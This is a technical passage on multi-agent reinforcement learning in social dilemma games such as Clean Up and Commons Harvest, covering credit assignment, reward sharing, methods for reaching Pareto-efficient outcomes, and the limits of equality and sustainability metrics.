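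An agent that cannot tell how much it contributes to the shared reward may stop contributing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Its idleness goes uncorrected because it keeps receiving the reward while others work. Exploration can even lower the shared reward, since a clumsy attempt to help may get in the way of a teammate that has already learned its job, and the drop discourages further attempts. Unlike a free rider, which gains by leaving the work to others, a lazy agent would receive more if it helped effectively, but it has failed to learn this.

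Fixed roles can develop in the same way. If one agent happens to learn to harvest well early on, the others may raise the total most by keeping out of its way, and they then get less practice at harvesting. Total reward does not favour an even division of work for its own sake. Specialisation isn't necessarily a failure. An agent that neither cleans nor harvests is wasted, but in Hughes and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, where agents did not train on a common reward, two agents in a successful group of five consistently did much of the cleaning.

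Researchers have developed several remedies. One, described by Du and colleagues, estimates the value of all the agents' actions together. To judge one agent's part, it subtracts the average value the group would have achieved had that agent acted differently, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each alternative action. The difference is closer to the agent's own contribution because the others' actions stay fixed in the comparison. MAPPO instead uses all the agents' observations to estimate future reward during training, though each agent's policy still uses only its own observations. In tests by Guo and colleagues, MAPPO did well in Clean Up, but its training was less stable, and in two other games it did worse than simpler agents with a common reward.

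### Mixing own and shared reward

A designer can also give each agent a mixture of its own reward and everyone else's. In one version, which Du and colleagues call altruism, the agent receives

(1 − β) × own reward + β × average reward of the whole group

with β between 0 and 1. In reward exchange, the version in *SocialJax*, each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

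s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the other agents

The exchange leaves the total unchanged, because whatever one agent gives away the others receive.

The two formulas describe the same family of mixtures, but their parameters are easy to misread. A learner's incentives depend on how much another agent's reward counts relative to its own, a ratio that runs from 0 for purely individual reward to 1 for common reward. With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to s = 1/4 and to β = 7/8. An agent with β = 7/8 therefore values its own apple twice as much as anyone else's, even though β is close to 1.

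Guo and colleagues trained agents at ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and looked for the smallest ratio whose return was at least 95 per cent of the best return in each game. They call this the least exchange needed to resolve the conflict between individual and group. The games include Coop Mining, in which an agent can mine iron alone but needs partners to mine the more valuable gold, and Gift Refinement, in which tokens triple when one agent gives them to another.

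| Game | Return, own reward only | Smallest sufficient ratio | Return at that ratio | Return, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 0.5 | 162 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, closed | 71 | 0.75 | 323 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest, partnership | 69 | 0.75 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0.5 | **1,780** | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 0.25 | 727 | 726 |
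| Mushrooms | 232 | 0.5 | 415 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 1 | 505 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 0.5 | 260 | 227 |

In every game, agents did better with some reward sharing than with none. Complete sharing (common reward) was necessary in only two games, and in Clean Up its return was little more than half that of a ratio of 0.5. That gap of 810 is large even given the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 90 under common reward.

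The 95 per cent threshold makes some of the pass-or-fail results look more clear-cut than they are. A ratio of 0.75 failed in the open version of Commons Harvest, where its return of 393 was 93.6 per cent of the best, but passed in the partnership version with 95.9 per cent. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The threshold also applies only to return, so a ratio could pass with one agent taking nearly everything.

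Guo and colleagues suggest that agents in Clean Up reach a higher total when their rewards give less weight to the others' returns because some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier. The earlier calculation supports this. At a ratio of 0.5, the variance an agent faces is σ² from its own return plus a quarter of σ² from each of the six others, or 2.5σ², compared with 7σ² under common reward. Relative to this noise, the effect of better harvesting on the agent's own reward is about 67 per cent larger than under common reward. The benefit of cleaning for the other agents counts half as much, but because there is less noise, it is only about 16 per cent smaller relative to the noise.

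Their count of cleaned tiles in Clean Up was about 110 under common reward and 107 at the best ratio. This small difference is further evidence that the shortfall under common reward probably came from poor harvesting or badly timed cleaning, not from neglect of the river.

A second method in *SocialJax* had a higher total in Clean Up than common-reward training, even though common reward trains agents on the total itself. This method gives each agent its own reward minus a penalty that depends on how that reward compares with the other agents' average. At its most altruistic setting, the agents had a return of about 1,411.

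### Sums and logarithms in Clean Up

Xu and colleagues compared common-reward training with an alternative that gives more weight to agents with low returns. They trained seven agents to play Clean Up, using the *SocialJax* implementation. In one set of runs, all the agents tried to maximise the sum of their returns. In the other, they tried to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their returns, which ranks outcomes in the same way as Nash welfare. Each agent had its own neural networks and started every episode at a random position.

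Surprisingly, the agents trained on summed returns ate only about 40 apples per episode in total by the end of training, while those trained on summed logarithms ate about 120. With summed returns, only two agents learned to harvest, and the other five cleaned or did nothing. With summed logarithms, all seven ate similar amounts.

When the agents were trained on total reward, the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. It is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and rises with inequality. For seven agents, its maximum is 6/7, or about 0.86, reached when one agent gets everything. If two agents had shared all the apples equally, it would have been 5/7, or about 0.71. A value near 0.8 therefore suggests that even the two harvesters had very unequal shares in a typical episode.

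Tripling the total was probably not a Pareto improvement. The two harvesters averaged about 20 apples each under the sum, and the seven agents averaged about 17 under the logarithms, so at least one harvester seems to have been better off under the sum. But the outcome under the sum was probably not Pareto-efficient, because a group that can gather 120 apples could presumably let the two harvesters keep their 40 and leave about 80 for the other five.

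The experiment also shows that random starting positions are not enough to meet the condition for the role lottery, since the same two agents still did the harvesting. Each agent learned with its own networks, so roles were tied to particular agents rather than starting positions. If one network controlled all seven agents and could not distinguish them, an agent's role would depend on where it started, and random starts would give every agent the same expected return.

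Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to credit assignment, because under the sum each agent learns from rewards that may have nothing to do with its own actions. The logarithmic version divides each agent's advantage by that agent's estimated return, which they argue greatly reduces the weight of other agents' rewards. This is only partly right, because the update divides the agent's own advantage too. If all seven agents have the same estimated return, every advantage is divided by the same number, and the two objectives produce updates in the same direction. The directions can differ when estimated returns are unequal. If one agent has an estimated return of 2 apples and another has 10, an extra apple counts for 0.5 when it goes to the first and 0.1 when it goes to the second. This greater weight on the poorer agent's reward encourages that agent to learn to harvest and the richer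 agent to help it.

The experiment was limited to one game and to episodes of 100 steps, which Xu and colleagues kept short to study the benefit of starting near the apples. Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up adds no pollution in the first 50 steps, so if the same setting applied here, pollution began to build up only halfway through each episode. Training lasted 300,000 steps, compared with 300 million for Clean Up in *SocialJax*. For the logarithmic agents, Xu and colleagues put their new advantage function into a standard algorithm without proving that each update still improves the policy or that the agents converge to an equilibrium. The missing proofs are a reason for caution about the logarithmic results, but they don't explain why the sum did so badly.

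### Was it the learning or the objective?

A defender of total reward can reply that the agents gathered only 40 apples because they failed to learn, not because their objective was wrong, and this is surely right. The logarithmic agents gathered 120 in the same game, a far higher total than that of the agents trained to maximise it. Training on the sum therefore did not find the policy with the highest total, so the experiment cannot show that such a policy is unequal.

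Other results support the reply. When Xu and colleagues varied how much the logarithmic agents cared about one another, full sharing produced the lowest total and the least equality, while a weight of 0.7 on the others produced the highest total. Caring less about others thus helped even when agents weren't trained on the sum, which is consistent with a credit assignment problem. The separate networks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues found that agents learned about equally well with separate and shared networks, though with a thousand times as much training. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest trying stronger algorithms on the sum.

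However, they compared the sum with the logarithms only at full sharing. Agents that gave each other's rewards half the weight of their own, without logarithms, might have done just as well. The *SocialJax* results make this plausible for total reward but provide no evidence about equality.

The reply is a weaker defense of the sum as a training objective, because a designer gets the policy that training finds, not the best one the objective allows. Longer training did not remove the problem in *SocialJax*, where agents with a common reward still fell well short of those with a partial exchange. This evidence suggests that someone who wants a high total in Clean Up should train on a different objective and use the total to check the result.

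Better learning would not necessarily make rewards more equal either. Xu and colleagues note that apples in their game grew back too fast for seven agents to make them scarce. The total therefore depended largely on how many agents were harvesting, and having more of them harvest raised both the total and equality. If apples were scarce enough for two harvesters to eat everything that grew, training on the total would give even a perfect learner no incentive to leave any for the other five.

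## How can Pareto efficiency be trained for or tested?

Researchers cannot train agents towards a Pareto-efficient outcome with the criterion alone, because it describes a set of outcomes without specifying which one to aim for. It also only classifies outcomes as efficient or inefficient, while training requires a number that rises as behaviour improves. Researchers can prove that a joint policy is inefficient by finding one alternative that makes some agent better off and none worse off, but to prove that it is efficient they must rule out every such alternative.

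In games where any gain for one agent is a loss for another, every joint policy is Pareto-efficient, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out. The criterion therefore gives no guidance in these games, since even agents that had learned nothing would meet it.

### Games with one outcome that is best for everyone

One way around the problem is to study only games in which all agents prefer the same outcome. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this with "no-conflict" games, in which any joint policy that maximises one agent's return also maximises every other agent's. The agents' rewards may differ, but the outcome they all prefer is Pareto-efficient and has the highest total reward.

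Agents that learn separately may not reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. In the paper's stag hunt, two agents each choose A or B. They get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 3. Early in training, the other agent's choices are nearly random, so A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5. Ordinary training therefore makes both agents more likely to choose B, which lowers the average reward for A further, and both settle on B and get 2 each.

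Pareto Actor-Critic changes what each agent expects of the others. During training, a network called the critic estimates agent i's return for every combination of its own action aᵢ and the others' actions a₋ᵢ. The algorithm then calculates the advantage of aᵢ in state s as

max over a₋ᵢ of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s)

where Qᵢ is the critic's estimate and Vᵢ(s) is the estimated value of the state. Each agent thus learns as though the others will do whatever suits it best. In the stag hunt A is then worth 4 and B is worth 3, whatever the other agent is really doing, and both agents learn to choose A.

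This optimism helped in tests over five random seeds. In Boulder Push, two agents gain by pushing a boulder together and lose by pushing it alone. Agents trained with Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training because they kept attempting the joint push, but they finished with higher returns than agents trained with any other method tested. However, finding the maximum can take a lot of computation. With seven agents and eight actions each, the critic would have to evaluate 8⁶, or 262,144, combinations of the others' actions for each action of one agent. A version that models agents in pairs needs less computation, but it missed the best outcome in a three-agent game where all three had to coordinate.

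The same optimism does harm in a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, an agent that expects the other agent to choose whatever benefits the first agent most values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5. Both agents therefore learn to defect and get 1 each, which is the only Pareto-inefficient outcome. In Escape Room, every agent would go to the door and expect the others to pull the lever.

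### Fixing the weights in advance

Where interests conflict, a designer can give each agent a positive weight and maximise the weighted sum of returns, since any outcome that does so is efficient. The method in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* does this with very little communication. The agents play a one-step game many times. In an initial phase they act at random, and after each round every agent broadcasts one bit, which means "content" if it is 1. An agent whose utility uᵢ exceeds its own minimum broadcasts a 1 with probability

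ε^(1 − wᵢuᵢ)

and otherwise broadcasts a 0. Here wᵢ is the agent's weight, ε is a small number that all the agents share, and the utilities are on a scale that keeps wᵢuᵢ below 1. Each agent counts how often each of its actions coincided with a 1 from everybody. When the phase ends, it plays its most approved action from then on.

The method works because multiplying the agents' probabilities adds their exponents. The probability that all n agents broadcast a 1 is ε^(n − W), where W is the weighted sum of their utilities, so this happens most often for the joint action with the largest W. With two agents and ε = 0.01, both broadcast a 1 about 2.5 times as often for a joint action with W = 1.2 as for one with W = 1.

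The paper proves that the expected shortfall from the best W grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof requires a single best joint action, because otherwise each agent might pick its part of a different one. It also requires a very small ε. Suppose ten agents have two actions each, all 1,024 joint actions are acceptable, the best W is 8, and the next best is 7.5. Then ε must be below about one in a million, and even the best joint action gets unanimous approval only about once in a trillion plays. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a group of that size.

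The method takes the weights as given, and, as in any weighted sum, they determine which agents benefit. The method also relies on agents to signal honestly, because an agent that broadcast a 1 only after its favourite outcome could steer the whole group towards that outcome.

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method for Markov games, also maximises a sum of the agents' values, weighted equally, while limiting each agent's regret, which is what it could gain by swapping its action for another. The method aims for Pareto-efficient correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and none gains by departing from it. But the limit on regret rules out some joint policies, and one of those may Pareto-dominate the result. The result is then Pareto-efficient only compared with other equilibria, as with the equilibrium that has the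 highest total.

### Learning a set and choosing later

A designer who doesn't want to fix the weights can train many joint policies and let someone else choose. This is common in multi-objective learning, where one learner or team faces several goals, such as low cost and short travel time. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) describe the aim as a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every preference the eventual user might have. In their example, a patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects may be unable to state an exact formula for the trade-off in advance but can still choose from a list of treatments.

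A single network can learn policies for many preferences, which avoids the waste of training a separate network for each. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) builds on methods that give the network the weights on the objectives as an extra input alongside the state. Training repeatedly draws new weights, and afterwards the user enters the weights they want. The network learns the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the network a desired return vector and trains it on the actions that previously led to similar returns. The paper tests this method on planning transport networks for Xi'an and Amsterdam,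 where each objective can stand for a different group of residents.

In both of these papers, a single learner has several objectives. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train several agents that all receive the same list of team rewards. A user sets the team's weights, and each agent learns its own weights, which the algorithm adjusts based on whether they improve the team's result. Pareto efficiency in this setting concerns trade-offs between the team's goals, and it does not protect any individual agent because no agent has its own reward.

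A researcher could apply these methods to self-interested agents by treating each agent's return as one objective. The set of joint policies would then grow quickly with the number of agents. If weights come in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 ways to weight two agents and 8,008 ways to weight seven. The agents' interests would still conflict when the user picked a joint policy from the set, because every agent would have to follow it, including those that would have preferred another.

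### Letting no agent fall below a baseline

The remaining approach gives each agent i a baseline bᵢ and maximises total reward subject to

Rᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for every agent i

The solution is Pareto efficient because any joint policy that dominated it would also meet the baselines and have a higher total. It is also a Pareto improvement on the baseline, unless every agent gets exactly its baseline reward. The minimum utilities in the single-bit method are a constraint of this kind.

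Algorithms often enforce such constraints with Lagrange multipliers. Agent i's return gets a weight of 1 + μᵢ, where the multiplier μᵢ rises while that return is below the agent's baseline. The designer sets the baselines, and the algorithm searches for weights that bring every agent up to its baseline.

The baseline can be what the agents would get without an agreement. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a mediator, a program that agents may let choose their actions. The mediator maximises the total reward of the agents that delegate to it, provided that none of them gets less than if no agent had delegated. With two agents, delegating never leaves an agent worse off. The paper tests the mediator in a cleanup game where cleaning carries a penalty, so an agent that cleans alone could otherwise end up worse off.

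*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) has agents propose commitments to one another, and constrains the proposals so that each agent's expected return under them is at least what it would expect from the agents' ordinary actions. The paper adds this constraint because self-interested agents can otherwise get stuck in mutual defection, even when a better agreement is also an equilibrium. The minimum return set by the constraint changes during training because the agents' ordinary policies keep changing.

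*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) sets a stricter condition for games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf. No player may end up worse off than under the default programs, whatever those are. If the defaults would reach an inefficient outcome, a "renegotiation" step replaces it with a Pareto improvement.

An algorithm can also treat the current joint policy as the baseline and look for a small change that raises every agent's return. Multiple-gradient descent, which *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) refines, does this. The gradient of an agent's return is the direction of policy change that raises it fastest. The algorithm takes the shortest weighted average of the agents' gradients and moves in that direction. Suppose the policies have two adjustable parameters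 and the gradients are (1, 0) for one agent and (−3, 4) for the other. Moving along their sum, (−2, 4), lowers the first agent's return. The shortest average is (0.5, 0.5), with weights of 7/8 and 1/8, and moving along it raises both returns at the same rate.

The algorithm stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change helps everyone, but such a point may be far from efficient. If all seven agents in Clean Up stay in the apple field with certainty, giving any one of them a slight tendency to clean changes nobody's return, so every gradient is zero and the algorithm stops with no apples eaten. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) adjusts gradients only where an agent's individual objective conflicts with the collective one, and proves that neither objective ever falls under this method. This protects gains already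 made, but it also prevents the method from lowering the return of an agent that starts out with too much.

An unfair baseline therefore produces an unfair result. Suppose two agents could share ten apples, but without an agreement one drives the other off and gets 7 apples to the other's 1. The constraint allows any division from (9, 1) to (7, 3) and forbids (5, 5). In Escape Room, a baseline set at the returns from fixed roles allows no change in any agent's return, whereas a baseline of 0 for every agent allows rotation. Agents that know how the baseline is set may also try to shift it, for example by threatening to fire beams if there is no agreement.

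A designer could instead choose a baseline that no agent can influence, such as an equal share of some modest total. But a baseline can be too high for any joint policy to meet. For example, if each of the five agents in Escape Room must get at least 4, the group needs a total reward of 20 but can produce at most 17.

### Comparing two training runs

The simplest way to compare two runs is to check, agent by agent, whether one Pareto-dominates the other. This makes sense when it matters which agent is which, for instance when one robot is faster than the others or when a researcher compares the same agents before and after further training.

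Agent labels are often arbitrary across separate runs. If identical agents start from random networks, agent 3 in one run shares only its number with agent 3 in another. A researcher can then sort each run's returns from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. For example, neither (4, 2) nor (1, 3) dominates the other, but sorted they become (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the first is better in both positions. This is the Suppes–Sen principle. Michailidis and colleagues use the same comparison, though not the name, at one end of an adjustable scale.

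Generalised Lorenz dominance goes further by comparing running sums of the agents' returns, starting with the poorest agent. The first sum is the lowest return, the second adds the next lowest, and the last is the total. One run dominates another if none of its running sums is lower and at least one is higher. In an example from Michailidis and colleagues, an agent with 8 gives 3 to an agent with 0. The running sums change from 0 and 8 to 3 and 8, so (5, 3) dominates (8, 0).

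Here are five invented runs with three agents each.

| Run | Returns of agents 1, 2, 3 | Sorted | Running sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 10 |
| B | 6, 1, 5 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 6, 12 |
| C | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 5, 6 | 2, 7, 13 |
| D | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 8, 13 |
| E | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 5, 15 |

Comparing the runs agent by agent shows that B dominates A but leaves the other nine pairs unranked. Comparing sorted rewards ranks four pairs, with B, C and D each above A, and C above B. Comparing running sums of the sorted rewards ranks six pairs, giving the order D, C, B, A from best to worst. None of these tests ranks E against any other run, because E has both the highest total and the lowest minimum.

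Sorting preserves every ranking made by the agent-by-agent test, and running sums preserve every ranking made by sorting. Each test assumes more about the welfare function than the one before. Agent-by-agent dominance holds when every welfare function that rises with each agent's return ranks the same run higher. Sorting requires agreement only among those that also ignore the agents' labels. Running sums require it only among those that also never fall when a richer agent passes reward to a poorer one without reversing their order. The plain total is one of these functions because such transfers leave it unchanged, so a run with a lower total can never dominate by running sums. If the running sums cross, as they do for D and E, reasonable welfare functions rank the runs differently and the researcher has to choose between those functions.

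Sorting and running sums also require rewards to be comparable between agents. If agent 2's rewards were on a scale twice as large, C would become (2, 12, 5) and D would become (4, 8, 5). C's running sums would be 2, 7, 19 and D's would be 4, 9, 17, so D would no longer dominate C. The agent-by-agent test would still give the same answers.

### Noise between seeds

Measured returns are averages over a limited number of episodes and seeds, and a claim of dominance requires the comparison to be correct for every agent. If noise is independent across agents, two equally good methods tested with two agents will appear to show dominance, in one direction or the other, half the time. In larger groups, real dominance is easy to miss. If a method is better for all seven agents, and each agent's average has a 90 per cent chance of showing it, all seven averages will show it only 48 per cent of the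 time.

*Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) ranked algorithms by whether any other algorithm had higher average utility for both players across 100 random games. Among the algorithms that ignored risk, a gradient method came out best with averages of 5.93 and 6.09, ahead of a planning method with 5.50 and 5.88. But the standard deviations were around 5. If the two sets of results were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than either difference, so the ranking of these two methods could be due to chance. If both methods played the same games, comparing them game by game could be more precise, but the paper reports only the spread for each method.

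If an agent's expected return is the same under both methods, its measured difference will be negative about half the time, no matter how many seeds are run. A researcher can instead choose a tolerance in advance, such as half an apple, and test whether each agent's loss is smaller than that. Because every agent must pass its own test, there is no need to correct for the number of tests. The claim that at least one agent gained does need a correction if the researcher bases it on the largest of seven gains.

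The order of sorting and averaging also matters. If one agent takes all ten apples in the first run and the other takes them all in the second, averaging by label gives (5, 5) and hides the inequality. Sorting within every episode can exaggerate inequality, since agents that rotate roles in Escape Room would look as unequal as agents with fixed roles. A better method is to average each agent's return over the episodes of one run, sort those averages, and then average across runs. Each run needs many episodes, because sorting turns leftover noise into apparent inequality. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, two agents with the same expected return will on average appear to differ by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of their measured averages.

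### Looking for something better

All of these tests compare runs with each other. A run that no other run dominates may still be far from the frontier, and in most learned environments the frontier is unknown. For small problems with one decision-maker and several costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how to find it exactly. Policies along the edge between two neighbouring corners of the frontier can be reached by randomising the action in a single state, so with 100 states and five actions, a corner has at most 400 efficient neighbours. But a grid in which 100 cells may each hold an apple has about 10³⁰ states. Xia and Herrmann call the true set of efficient joint policies "generally intractable" in complex problems and use a finite approximation instead.

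Checking one agent at a time takes much less computation, but it can miss improvements that need coordination. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two agents and two shared objectives, in which each agent controls one number between −1 and 1. Raising either number always helps the first objective and hurts the second, so neither agent alone can improve one objective without harming the other. But if the agents move together from (0, 0) to (1/4, −1/4), the first objective rises by about 1.6 per cent and the second by about 5.3 per cent.

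An outside observer may not know the agents' rewards. For this case, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) derives conditions under which recorded behaviour is consistent with Pareto efficiency, along with a statistical test for noisy data, and applies them to drones tracked by radar. Researchers who wrote the reward functions need to know instead whether the agents are efficient under those particular rewards.

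Researchers can test a trained joint policy π for Pareto efficiency by using the agents' own returns as the baseline. They maximise total reward subject to no agent i getting less than Rᵢ(π), its return under π. If π is efficient, the highest total under that constraint is U(π), the total reward under π. If π is inefficient, some joint policy that meets the constraint has a higher total and dominates π. In the Clean Up experiment of Xu and colleagues, where two of seven agents did all the harvesting, a researcher could continue training while holding those two at about 20 apples each. If any of the other five began to eat as well, the original outcome was inefficient. If none did, the search may have missed a better joint policy, because training reaches only some of the possible ones.

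## What do equality and sustainability metrics measure, and what do they miss?

Equality metrics measure how evenly agents share their reward, and sustainability metrics measure how late in an episode the reward arrives. Neither depends on the total amount of reward or identifies which agents receive less than others. A group can therefore score well on both while every agent receives little reward, or while one agent in a large group receives none.

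### The four formulas

Because they thought no single number could track a group with mixed incentives, Perolat and colleagues described their Commons Harvest agents with four metrics. For N agents in an episode of T steps, with Rᵢ as the return of agent i, these are:

Utilitarian: U = average over episodes of (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Sustainability: S = average over episodes of (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward

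Peace: P = average over episodes of (NT − steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

U is total reward per time step. P is the average number of agents in play at any moment. In a 1,000-step episode with twelve agents, P is 12 if no beam hits anyone, and each 25-step time-out lowers it by 0.025. Missed shots and threats don't affect P, so a group in which one agent keeps the others out of its patch without hitting them still gets the maximum score.

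Peace (P) makes sense only in games with time-outs. Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out with a fine, which leaves every agent in play, so P would always have equalled N. In their paper, P instead stands for the amount of waste cleaned.

### How the equality metric behaves

The double sum in E adds up the difference in return between every pair of agents, counting each pair twice. Dividing it by 2N times the total return gives the Gini coefficient, and E is one minus that. If all the returns are equal, E is 1. If one agent gets everything, its return exceeds each of the other N − 1 agents' returns by the full total, so the Gini coefficient is (N − 1)/N and E is 1/N. This is the lowest possible score when no return is negative, and it equals 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve. More generally, if k agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, E is k/N, so E is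 still about 0.92 when eleven of twelve agents share equally and one gets nothing.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* divides by N − 1 in its equality metric instead of N, as in the 2017 formula. This makes the metric 0 whenever one agent takes everything, regardless of group size. The table compares the two versions.

| Returns | Total | Equality, 2017 formula | Equality with N − 1 |
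|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (50, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| (8, 8, 2, 2) | 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| (2, 6, 6, 6) | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| (4, 4, 4, 8) | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With N − 1 in place of N, equality is 0 whenever one agent collects all the reward, but the score then changes when a group is duplicated. Two copies of the pair (8, 2) make the group (8, 8, 2, 2), which most people would call as unequal as the pair. The 2017 formula gives both groups the same score, while the N − 1 version gives the larger group a higher one. Neither version makes groups of different sizes fully comparable, so a reader needs to know both the formula and the number of agents to interpret an equality of 0.7.

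Four agents with one apple each get a perfect score in both versions, because E depends only on the agents' shares of the total. This happens in practice. In a two-agent version of Commons Harvest in the same paper, agents trained only on their own rewards had the highest equality of any method, 0.99, with a total about a third below the best. (The comparison used a single random seed.)

The rows (2, 6, 6, 6) and (4, 4, 4, 8) have the same total and the same equality, E. In the first, one agent has fallen far behind the rest, while in the second, one agent has pulled ahead and nobody is badly off. The lowest return distinguishes the two rows (2 in the first, 4 in the second), but E does not. E also stays the same if any two agents swap returns, so it cannot show that the slower robot, or the one that starts furthest from the apples, always gets the least.

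Penalties cause a different problem, because they can make the total return zero or negative. Suppose five agents eat 20 apples each and one of them fines another once, which subtracts the usual 1 from its own return and 50 from its target's. The returns are (19, 20, 20, 20, −30), the total is 49, and E is 0.18. If it fines the same agent again, the returns are (18, 20, 20, 20, −80), the total is −2, and E is 41.4, although its maximum should be 1. If the total is exactly zero, E is undefined, as happens with selfish agents in Escape Room, who end up with 0 each.

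Negative totals are common early in training. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that every method it tested in Clean Up began with negative returns, because agents acting at random often fired the punishing beam. An equality curve would be meaningless for that period. A researcher who expects penalties can instead plot the average difference between agents' rewards, which doesn't require dividing by the total. Both measures require agents' rewards to be comparable, and the Gini coefficient also requires a meaningful zero.

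### One episode or many

The 2017 formula for E uses the returns from one episode, whereas the other three formulas average over episodes. A researcher with many episodes can calculate E for each and average the results, or average each agent's returns first and calculate E once. This choice affects the result whenever agents take turns, just as it does when returns are sorted.

In the five-agent Escape Room, every episode with the highest total has an equality of 0.22, whether or not the roles rotate. If returns are averaged across episodes before equality is computed, equality is 1 under full rotation and 0.22 with fixed roles. When every episode has the same positive total, averaging first cannot lower the measured equality, because an agent's above-average return in one episode can offset its below-average return in another.

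Averaging rewards before measuring equality is the wrong choice for agents that need something every time. A delivery robot that gets no charge today cannot make up for it with a double charge tomorrow. It may be best to report equality both before and after averaging, since a large gap between the two is evidence that agents take turns or that differences due to luck even out.

### When rewards arrive

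Sustainability was designed for games in which a greedy group collects a lot of reward early and then has none left to collect. In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that collect apples at an even pace have an S of about 500. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) divides S by the length of the episode, so an even pace gives 0.5. Its selfish agents scored only 0.1 in Commons Harvest, meaning that the average collection time was a tenth of the way through the episode.

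The two definitions also differ in how they average. Perolat and colleagues take each agent's average time and then average over agents, whereas Eccles and colleagues describe an average over apples. Suppose one agent eats 99 apples at an average time of step 100, and another eats a single apple at step 900. The average over agents is 500, which looks like an even pace. The average over apples is 108, which better reflects that nearly all the apples were eaten early.

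A higher S isn't always better. Apples left on the ground at the end of an episode add nothing to the total, so a group maximizing total reward in Commons Harvest would hold back for most of the episode and strip the field just before the end, which puts S above the halfway mark. But a group that wasted the first half of the episode and then started eating would also score above it. In Clean Up, where no apples grow until somebody cleans, a slow start raises S even if nobody conserves anything. Hughes and colleagues plot sustainability for Commons Harvest but not for Clean Up, which seems the right choice.

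The metric also doesn't measure quantity. Ten apples eaten at regular intervals produce the same S as a thousand, and a reward of 10 counts the same as a reward of 1, because the formula uses only the times at which rewards are positive. It therefore ignores penalties. It also leaves out the state of the resource, so a group that strips one patch after another at a steady pace scores 0.5 even though it leaves the field empty.

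Finally, an agent that never earns a positive reward has no average reward time, and the formula doesn't specify how to count it. This choice can greatly change the result. Suppose two of seven agents do all the harvesting, as in the Clean Up experiment of Xu and colleagues, and harvest at an even pace over 1,000 steps. Leaving out the other five gives an S of 500. Counting their time as 0 gives 143, which looks like early collapse, and counting it as 1,000 gives 857, which looks like great restraint. Studies in which some agents earn nothing need to state how they count those agents, or readers can't interpret the sustainability figures.

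### Who does the work

Returns do not show who cleaned the river, since agents usually get no direct reward or penalty for cleaning. Eccles and colleagues therefore plotted the agents' total contribution and how equally they contributed. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* defines two metrics based on this idea. Contribution, C, is the total number of cleaning actions per time step across all agents. The "mutual metric", M, is the equality formula with N − 1, applied to the agents' counts of cleaning actions instead of their returns.

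The paper tested both in a two-agent version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Its method gives each agent a utility that rises with the other's return and favours an even split. The table compares the method's results with those of three alternatives, all averaged over ten random seeds.

| Training | Reward per step | Equality of reward | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of labour |
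|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | **0.31** | **0.77** | **0.30** | **0.74** |
| Common reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
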